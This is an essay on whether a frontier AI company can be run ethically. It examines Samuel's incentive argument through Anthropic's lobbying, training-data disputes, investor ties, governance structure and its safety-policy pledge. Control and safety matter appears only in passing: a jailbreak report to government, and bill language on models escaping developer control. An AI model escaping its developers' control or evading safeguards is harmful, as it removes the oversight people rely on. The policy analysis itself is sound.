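# Can a big AI company be run ethically? Sigal Samuel's 2024 argument about Anthropic

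## What Samuel argued, and the first objection to it

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. Dario Amodei, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started the company in early 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other OpenAI colleagues. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that its first funding was $124 million and noted that Anthropic called itself an AI "safety and research" company, while OpenAI used "research and deployment". According to Fortune, the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI cared too much about commercial products and too little about safety. This usual account is probably incomplete.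 A report summarised by The Decoder also attributes the split to quarrels over power, trust and recognition.

As late as September 2026, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as a lab that had long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety, and noted that most public criticism went to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, first issued in September 2023, committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. But by the summer of 2024, the news about Anthropic was less flattering. The company was pressing for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models, and website owners were complaining about its data-collecting software. On 9 August, the AI newsletter Transformer said the fight over the bill was once again the week's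 big story, and reported that the British competition authority had opened a merger inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

### The argument

Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, had drawn these stories together four days earlier. Samuel (2024), in *It’s practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, asked how the company that "was supposed to be the good AI company" had come to this, and blamed the rewards on offer in the industry more than the people running the firm. She wrote as a reporter, moving from one news item to the next, and did not number her premises. Set in order, they come to roughly this:

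1. A frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable of its time, takes enormous computing power and enormous amounts of data to train, and a company that builds slowly soon stops being at the frontier.
2. To pay for the computing power the company needs investors, and to keep its place it has to race its rivals.
3. Investors and rivals between them reward early release, taking data without asking, and light regulation.
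4. Good intentions and a company's own rules do not withstand these rewards.
5. So, if the public wants safe AI, government has to change the rewards.

This is the incentive argument. It depends mostly on the fourth step, since plenty of people inside the industry accept the first three. Samuel quoted one of them, Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, who had said in an interview a year earlier that "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours". Clark also said in that interview that the commitments that really mattered would have to come from governments. But the existence of a pressure doesn't prove that companies give in to it, so Samuel needed cases to show that they do.

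Samuel grouped her cases under three things a frontier developer has to do. Under building and deploying models, she put Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, in which the company asked California to punish actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Under gathering data, she put website owners' complaints about scraping, and under raising cash, the money from Amazon and Google. The lobbying had happened, and the website owners said the scraping had too, but her point about investors was a forecast. She wrote that to keep investors happy, AI companies "may feel pressure" to release an advanced model without being sure that it is safe. She did not report that Anthropic had done so.

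Samuel's argument depends heavily on her choice of Anthropic. If OpenAI had cut corners, a reader could blame its management. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and Samuel found the same "growing pains" at their company three years later. She reasons that if these people cannot resist the incentives, others will not either. That is a reasonable way to argue from a single example, provided that Anthropic really was the company most likely to resist and that the incentives caused the conduct.

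For her general conclusion, Samuel relied on Amy Webb, a futurist who heads the forecasting firm Future Today Institute. Webb told her "I don't think it's possible" for a company to advance the state of the art and still truly put ethics and safety first. Webb proposed that government reward companies that keep to high safety standards and penalise those that do not. Samuel pointed out that the United States already enforces safety standards in industries from pharmaceuticals to aviation. She added that social media companies had once made voluntary promises about safety while fighting laws that would have made those promises binding.

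The piece closes with an appeal to publishers and whistleblowers. This fits the argument because both groups can change a company's incentives without waiting for a legislature. Publishers own text that the developers need, and employees know things about a company's conduct that outsiders do not. Samuel also disclosed two financial ties. Future Perfect, the Vox section she writes for, is funded in part by the foundation of James McClave, an early investor in Anthropic, and Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. These ties could bias her in opposite directions, but neither affects whether the argument is sound.

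### The 2022 paper

Samuel's best evidence came from Anthropic itself. She cited *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic staff, including both Amodeis and Clark, wrote when the company was a year old. She reported that they had warned of incentives that "will push" companies to deploy models without fully knowing what the models could do.

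The paper describes an odd combination of the predictable and the unpredictable. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, falls along a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes) as developers increase computing power, data and model size together. A company can therefore estimate in advance how much a given investment will improve general performance, but not which particular abilities the model will gain. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent right. Ganguli and colleagues thought that harmful abilities might appear just as abruptly.

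They derived the incentives from this. Predictability makes a large model a fairly safe investment, unlike most speculative research, which gives companies an economic motive to build one. Scientists have a motive too, because much new research needs large models. Companies also gain prestige, which helps them recruit scarce researchers and sell their other services. They wrote that together these motives "have the potential to create an unusual situation" in which companies have strong incentives to develop and even deploy models while very unsure what the models can do. As evidence, they cited the burst of models of GPT-3's size that companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced, starting about a year after GPT-3.

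Samuel made the wording slightly stronger, changing "have the potential to create" to "will push", and left out the scientific motive. But the paper's conclusion is firmer than the sentence she took. In it, Ganguli and colleagues predict a proliferation of developers who "will have strong motivations to deploy these models" despite the possible harm to society. Samuel therefore used the paper fairly to show that the incentives exist and which way they push.

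Her other attribution is looser. She wrote that the Anthropic team had argued that safe AI requires changing the industry's incentive structure. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, if models kept growing in ability and cost, "it may be prudent to explore governance structures" that alter private companies' incentives. Their four other proposals concerned computing power for universities, red teaming (attacking one's own models to find their faults), better testing tools, and research into abrupt jumps in ability. That condition, at least, was true long before Samuel wrote. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at between one and ten million dollars, and by the autumn of 2023 Anthropic alone had raised at least $2.7 billion.

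The Anthropic team's 2022 proposals for changing the incentives matter more to the incentive argument. They wanted voluntary best practices that governments would later turn into standards and laws, which is close to Samuel's conclusion. They also suggested that a company might give board seats to people who represent civil society or academia instead of profit. Anthropic later tried something similar with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. So the team thought a company's own rules could help change its incentives. Samuel's fourth step, that such rules give way to the incentives, is her own addition, and she can't cite the paper in support of it.

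### Three meanings of "practically impossible"

Much of the disagreement about the article comes from its headline, which could mean at least three things. It might mean that no AI company can make an ethical choice that puts it at a disadvantage, because its competitors would ruin it. It might mean that every such company, however well led, will make some serious compromises. Or it might mean that no company can become safe enough without regulation, whatever it does by itself.

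Webb's unqualified sentence can be read as making the claim about ruin, but Samuel's text does little to support that claim, and a counterexample was on record. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer, told a reporter in 2023 that the company had "built something as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022" and had held it back because it did not feel able to release it safely. The decision hurt Anthropic commercially, but the company still went on to raise billions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name, and in mid-2023 Claude had hundreds of thousands of users, compared with more than 100 million for ChatGPT.

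The material under Samuel's three headings is evidence that companies compromise. Her conclusion that government must step in also requires that a company on its own cannot be safe enough, which does not automatically follow. Scraping websites without permission wrongs their owners, but it does not make a catastrophe more likely, and a company that does it could still be careful with dangerous models. Of her cases, lobbying and investors' money bear directly on safety, but data collection hardly does.

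The story of the unreleased Claude is in some ways better evidence for her conclusion than anything under the headings. Anthropic held its chatbot back out of caution, but a rival released one about six months later, and in July 2023 Anthropic opened Claude 2 to everyone. When the whole industry's behaviour matters, one company's restraint may achieve only a delay.

Anthropic's answer to this is what it calls the race to the top. Anthropic argues that when a safety-minded company at the frontier shows what can be done, its rivals do not want to look worse, and standards rise across the industry. If that works, a company can change its rivals' incentives without help from government. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the RSP. That is some evidence for the mechanism, though a company gives up far less by publishing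 a safety framework than by holding back a product. In the same post, Anthropic granted that the strictest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible to implement without collective action, which is very close to what Samuel had argued.

### Stein-Perlman's reply

Zach Stein-Perlman, who closely follows AI companies' safety practices, responded to the article on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He thought Samuel made some fine points but that her thesis was wrong. He wrote that Anthropic was doing much better than a maximally selfish company would, which was unsurprising because the people who run it have beliefs that may lead them to make sacrifices for safety. He also argued that the market was "clearly not so perfectly competitive" that any company that made such sacrifices would go bankrupt or become irrelevant.

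In standard economics, a firm under perfect competition earns just enough to survive, so any cost that its rivals don't bear will drive it out. The frontier AI market is far from perfectly competitive. It has only a handful of companies, their products differ, and their investors tolerate large losses in the hope of later gains. A company can therefore take on some costs that its rivals avoid, and how it uses that freedom depends on who runs it.

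The reply refutes the claim that any costly ethical choice means ruin. It does not refute the claim about compromise, which Stein-Perlman conceded. He wrote that being "kinda impure" is unavoidable for anyone who wants to run a frontier AI company, and gave training on the internet and taking investment as examples. The reply also does not settle whether companies can be safe enough without regulation. A company that can spend something on safety may still be unable to spend as much as safety requires, and the amount it can spend shrinks when rivals speed up.

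He also complained that the piece was one-sided. He thought it collected things that sound bad without asking whether Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety or how it compares with other frontier companies, although he added that this might be acceptable in an article meant to contribute facts to a debate. The commenter who had posted the excerpts under discussion agreed that much of the piece was unbalanced. The missing comparison weakens Samuel's argument about incentives. If incentives decided everything, companies under the same incentives would behave alike, so any lasting difference between Anthropic and its rivals would show that intentions and internal rules matter too. The omission does much less damage to her argument about regulation, because the best company in an industry can still fall short of what the public needs.

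Other commenters questioned whether incentives explained the lobbying at all. One pointed out that Anthropic was perhaps better placed than any competitor to comply with SB 1047, so a company thinking only of its profits might have welcomed the bill. The same commenter suggested a more generous motive. The bill would have created a new agency to issue guidance, and even someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes could doubt that the guidance would be good. If that was Anthropic's reason, its lobbying was at worst an error of judgement, and Samuel loses her main evidence.

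## Anthropic's lobbying, from SB 1047 to the 2026 draft federal bill

In its lobbying on SB 1047, Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would have let California seek penalties from AI developers before anything had gone wrong. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The July 2024 version required the developer of such a model to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for preventing catastrophes. The plan's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The developer also had to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. If the SSP fell short, the Attorney General could sue for large penalties.

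### The July letter

In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all of the company's proposed changes. Anthropic wanted to delete the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rules, the requirement that cloud companies identify their large customers, and the mentions of criminal penalties. It also asked for narrower whistleblower protections and for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of the bill's 72 hours.

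Anthropic's proposal would have kept the duty to write and publish a safety and security protocol (SSP), but replaced state standards with liability. If a defect in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, and so has a duty to try, whereas courts don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on its machine.

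Anthropic favored this design because best practices did not yet exist. Its own equivalent of an SSP, the RSP, was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet staff still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic called such plans "wet clay" and saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. In the same letter, it wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage these risks, which is also the premise of the incentive argument. Anthropic and Samuel therefore agreed that government had to act but disagreed about how it should do so.

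Samuel overstated the company's position by summing it up as taking no action until something had gone terribly wrong. Under Anthropic's terms, the state could still act before any harm occurred if a developer had no SSP, did not carry it out or made false statements about it, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. But the company decided what went into its SSP. A developer could publish a plan with one undemanding test, run the test and report the result honestly, and California would have had no grounds to step in until a catastrophe was imminent. Samuel was therefore close to right on the question that matters most for prevention, which is whether a company's precautions are good enough.

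Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Samuel that the proposal was like banning the drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. The comparison fits the lack of standards, though the proposal's exception for imminent risk is like letting the regulator pull a drug from sale. Anthropic could answer that AI safety, unlike medicine, has no agreed methods for trials, but a regulator can ask for evidence before the methods have settled. In 1938, the United States began requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, about a decade before the first modern randomised trials.

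Tegmark also accused the company of a procedural manoeuvre against the bill, but there is little evidence for this. Anthropic sent its proposed changes to the committee then considering the bill, the committee accepted many of them, and both houses later passed it. Anthropic did reserve the right to withhold support if it got only some of the changes it asked for, which is ordinary bargaining.

### How much liability can deter

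The letter's design relies on the threat of liability to make developers careful. That threat is weaker when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer is worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. In an example with invented numbers, a developer worth $5 billion can spend $100 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $400 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. Society's expected gain is $4 billion, forty times the cost. But the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it is worth, so the precaution is worth only 1 per cent of that, or $50 million, to its owners, and it declines. Only a developer worth at least $10 billion would accept. A larger catastrophe would not change the $5 billion developer's decision, because it has nothing more to lose.

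The example is harsher in one respect than Anthropic's letter, which proposed liability for a faulty SSP. Under that proposal, a developer that took proper precautions might escape liability altogether. If the initial risk had been 3 per cent, the precaution would then save the developer 3 per cent of $5 billion, or $150 million, which would make it worthwhile. But this works only if a court can say what proper precautions are, and Anthropic's whole argument was that nobody could say that yet.

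One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law made the developer carry $100 billion of cover, an insurer should be willing to cut the premium by up to $1 billion in return for the precaution, so the developer would take the precaution. The insurer would need to be able to pay claims and to inspect the developer's precautions, so someone would still be judging them before any harm occurred. Anthropic left insurance out of its July proposals but named it a month later as one possible way to make safety plans effective.

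Anthropic also replied that the regulator may be wrong. With the numbers above, if each order cost $100 million and a correct one was worth $4 billion, the regulator could be wrong 39 times in 40 and the benefits would still cover the costs. This assumes that a mistaken order only wastes money. If it locked the whole industry into a bad practice, as Anthropic feared, it could increase the risk, and such a simple calculation would not settle the matter.

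### The amendments, the second letter and the veto

In mid-August the committee made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. It dropped the Frontier Model Division from the bill, moved some of the division's powers to an existing state agency, and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, although the Attorney General could still seek a court order at that stage. Fortune (2024) reported that the amended bill also required yearly audits by an outside firm.

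On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It listed its remaining concerns, including the Attorney General's power to seek orders, and called the burden of compliance feasible "for companies like ours".

Whether this amounted to support is disputed. The subject line of the July letter included the words "support if amended", while that of the August letter gave only the bill's number and sponsor. The August letter fell well short of an endorsement, and Newsom could read it as supportive or not. In an account of the campaign posted on X on 7 December 2026, Amodei described the letter as cautiously supportive and said he had also telephoned the governor to repeat the company's position. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*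 (2026), carried the post in full translation.

Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. In his veto message he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic had made neither complaint. It had wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold, which would have left even fewer models under the law. Newsom's stated reasons are therefore no evidence that Anthropic's objections led to the veto.

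Amodei gives a political explanation for the lobbying. He says Anthropic concluded early that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and every large company detested it. He did not yet count Anthropic, with its 500 employees, as large. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote most of the July letter himself, and nearly persuaded the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. But the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic would not weaken it further for them. Amodei is an interested party and gave this account two years later, but it fits the letters, in which Anthropic presented its changes as a way to broaden support for the bill.

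The letters support the LessWrong commenter who thought Anthropic was well placed to comply. Anthropic had found its own plan a reasonable burden, while some other companies had no plan. But state standards would have taken away Anthropic's freedom to rewrite its plan, a freedom any developer would value.

Amodei also says that one investor made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. If so, Samuel's forecast about investors had already come true once when she published it, and on the subject of her first example. But in this case Anthropic did not do what the investor demanded.

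### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It required the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. According to KQED, in September Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill, which large business and technology groups still opposed. Newsom signed it later that month.

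In its endorsement, Anthropic warned that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety work. This closely matches Samuel's argument. The law covers only part of what Anthropic had called essential a year earlier. It requires companies to publish their plans but lets them decide what the plans contain, and it creates no new liability for a bad plan. Anthropic had warned in August 2024 that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

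Amodei again argues that nothing stronger could have passed. He says Anthropic had written a tougher draft, but the bill's authors made concessions so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He adds that SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in five other states, and that Anthropic played a key role in passing an Illinois law he calls the strongest AI law in the country.

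### The leaked draft of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more when it published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. This contained its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal to give governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and was sure to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

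Two days after the Axios report, the Trump administration used a similar power on Anthropic, with no legal procedure around it, by putting export controls on its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off access to both. Techdirt reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The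 Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

| | Anthropic's letter, July 2024 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None required | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
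| Action before harm | For a missing or unimplemented SSP, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce may ask a court to block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or over $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who sets safety standards | The developer | Not the government: Commerce gets no power to do so |
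| Liability | Developer shares it if a defective SSP contributed | State common law stays in place |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days for developers' safety incidents | 72 hours for an evaluator that finds an imminent risk |
| Other authorities | No limit on other governments | Overrides some state AI laws and bars other agencies from suspending a model |

The draft goes further than the letter in requiring outside evaluators and in spelling out how to stop a model. Neither would let a government agency write safety standards, but the reason for that was weaker by 2026. In August 2024 Anthropic had suggested that prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The draft came just over two years later, and it gave Commerce no way to write such rules even once those practices were established.

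Anthropic's draft would also have taken that chance away from the states. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the newsletter Transformer, made the fullest case against it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). He compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and a law in Illinois, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of automated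 AI research.

The instructions to the court drew the angriest response. The draft required the judge to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law. This is the most damaging of the criticisms, because a company that thought mainly about catastrophes would be unlikely to have overlooked the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

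### The company's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement with objections. Cimino wrote that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption text so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit it. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is large and open to abuse, but granted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.

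Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thought Cimino had missed the main fault. Some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so he thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He noted that workplace safety law, which Cimino had offered as a comparison, lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Amodei conceded more in his December post. In 凤凰网's translation, he takes responsibility for two mistakes: the team should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and the text's language on preemption was too broad. He says he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* also reported that he said the team had gone beyond its intended task. In October, however, a spokesperson had told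 the press that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

In 2024 Amodei went through SB 1047 line by line, but two years later he did not read the draft his staff sent to Congress, which protected the company from state legislatures, state courts and most of the federal government. This clears him of designing the draft's worst clauses, but it supports the incentive argument more than it weakens it, because incentives can shape a company's conduct in this way without anyone at the top deciding to give in to them.

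He still defends the use of courts. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it justify its decisions, while one that has to persuade a judge works more rigorously. This argument has some merit, and the export controls of June show why a developer would want a fixed procedure. But a judge can also review an order after it takes effect. The draft made the public bear the risk until the judge ruled, while Mowshowitz would have the developer bear it.

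### A seat at the table

Anthropic's lobbying is part of its case for why a safety-minded company should build frontier models at all. As Hashim describes it, the company has long held that leading in AI gives it access to policymakers in Washington, which it can use to argue for policies strong enough to address catastrophic risks. It clearly has that access, since California's legislators adopted many of its amendments in 2024 and congressional offices asked it in 2026 to put its framework into legal language.

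Anthropic's record of using its influence on AI legislation is mixed. SB 53 is the best example in its favour, because a large developer's support made it harder to call the bill unworkable. Anthropic got SB 1047 weakened, but the bill did not become law. The 2026 draft is the worst example, because lawmakers may treat a leading safety company's proposal as the most that anyone could reasonably ask for. Lawmakers listen to Anthropic because it is a frontier developer, but being one also gives it a large business to protect. Hashim saw the draft as self-protection by a company that the executive branch had targeted.

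Amodei has since promised to back mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and federal rules that mainly set minimum standards states can exceed. These proposals are stronger than the leaked draft. Anthropic announced its first corrections only after Politico had published the draft and outsiders had read it.

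## Training data, investors and the dropped safety pledge

Samuel accused Anthropic of taking training data without asking, and within a year a federal judge found that it had taken far more than she reported. Her prediction about investors is harder to judge, because Anthropic has since raised huge sums while giving its investors very few votes. The closest test of the first incentive she identified, the pressure to keep up with rivals, came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

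### Videos, websites and books

Samuel's main example about training data was the Pile, a large public collection of text that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released in 2020. In July 2024, reporters at Proof News found that the Pile contained the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos, and that Anthropic was among the companies that had trained models on it. YouTube's terms forbid this kind of automated copying. Anthropic answered that it had not created the dataset and referred questions about the terms to the dataset's creators. That is a weak defence, because EleutherAI had published a description of the Pile's contents that anyone training on it could have checked.

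She also reported a complaint from Matt Barrie, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, that Anthropic's crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, had visited the site 3.5 million times in four hours. Anthropic said it respected publishers' requests not to be crawled and was looking into the case. The same crawler caused trouble for LessWrong, the forum where Stein-Perlman answered Samuel, but the trouble eased after complaints. This suggests carelessness more than a policy of ignoring people, but it left website owners to notice the problem and pay for it. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's bots had returned to its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

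Two weeks after Samuel's article, three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. The evidence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed that in early 2021 a co-founder had downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that also formed part of the Pile. The company later downloaded at least five million copies from one pirate library and two million from another. It then switched to buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

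Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on the books was fair use, which requires no permission from the copyright holder, because the model learned from them to produce something different. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought. But he did not allow it to build a permanent library of pirated copies, and buying a book later did not undo the earlier theft. He noted that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog". This is very direct evidence for the incentive argument, since the company rejected a lawful route because it was slow.

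In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not admit wrongdoing. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have lost more than $70 billion at trial.

The $1.5 billion was under 1 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic that same month, and it came due four years after the downloads, by which time the company had become a frontier developer. But the sum was large compared with the price of the books. A second-hand copy costs a few dollars, and developers now know that pirating a book may cost several hundred times as much as buying it. Samuel thought that government had to change the incentives, and here a court did so, though only for piracy. The ruling left authors no claim against a developer that buys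 one copy of a book and trains on it.

### Amazon, Google and the Trust

When Samuel wrote, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google had committed about $2 billion. Competition authorities looked into whether such deals gave the largest technology companies control of a rival without a formal takeover, but none of them undid an investment. The British authority decided in September 2024 that Amazon's deal fell outside its merger rules, and in November that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described risks to competition but accused nobody of breaking the law. Two months later, in the case about Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

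Samuel worried about a subtler kind of influence. Clark's remark about "horrendously warped" incentives had covered Anthropic's own, and the company's main remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of stock. This stock lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number grew as time passed and the company raised money. By late 2024 they had the right to choose three of the five directors. Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, but did not say at the time how large it had to be.

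OpenAI had given Samuel a reason to doubt such bodies. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had full legal power over the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Samuel concluded that a board's legal power may have little effect once money is at stake.

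The Trust was slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reported that in October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The arrangement changed again when Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, the Trust elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither ordinary shareholders nor the big investors can outvote them. Amazon was to own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to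 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), but their shares generally carry no vote.

This protects the board from investors far better than the usual corporate structure does. But Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and the staff did more than anyone to bring Altman back. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. A chief executive backed by his staff, which is close to the same coalition, defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees would also lose a great deal of money if the Trust's directors made a decision that sank the share price. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. It acts mainly by choosing directors, and stopping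 a product launch that way would be slow.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue a public mission alongside profit. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. This is a weaker duty than putting the mission first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce it, and courts will accept almost any decision that informed directors make without a personal interest in it. The law would therefore protect a board that gave up profit for safety and, in most cases, one that gave up safety for profit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's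 benefit* (ABC News, 2026) called this "wiggle room".

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the founders' letter to prospective shareholders described Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, prospective investors were already influencing how Anthropic described itself.

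Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering in November raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing stockholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it.

A company with that much cash can survive the next year without pleasing investors, which weakens Samuel's prediction, but its spending plans support it. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the cash on hand and the new money together cover less than a third of that. Revenue has to pay for most of the rest, so it has to keep growing. The commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic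 S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Amazon and Google can also put pressure on Anthropic without voting, because they are its suppliers and sales channels. In the first nine months of 2026, 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic said in the filing, as EconoTimes reported, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". There is no public evidence that any of them has made Anthropic release a model before it was ready, which Samuel thought might happen.

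### The promise to stop

In the first version of the RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to match each level of ability with a required level of safeguards. If it could not put the safeguards in place, it would stop training more capable models until it could, a commitment that investors would not have asked for.

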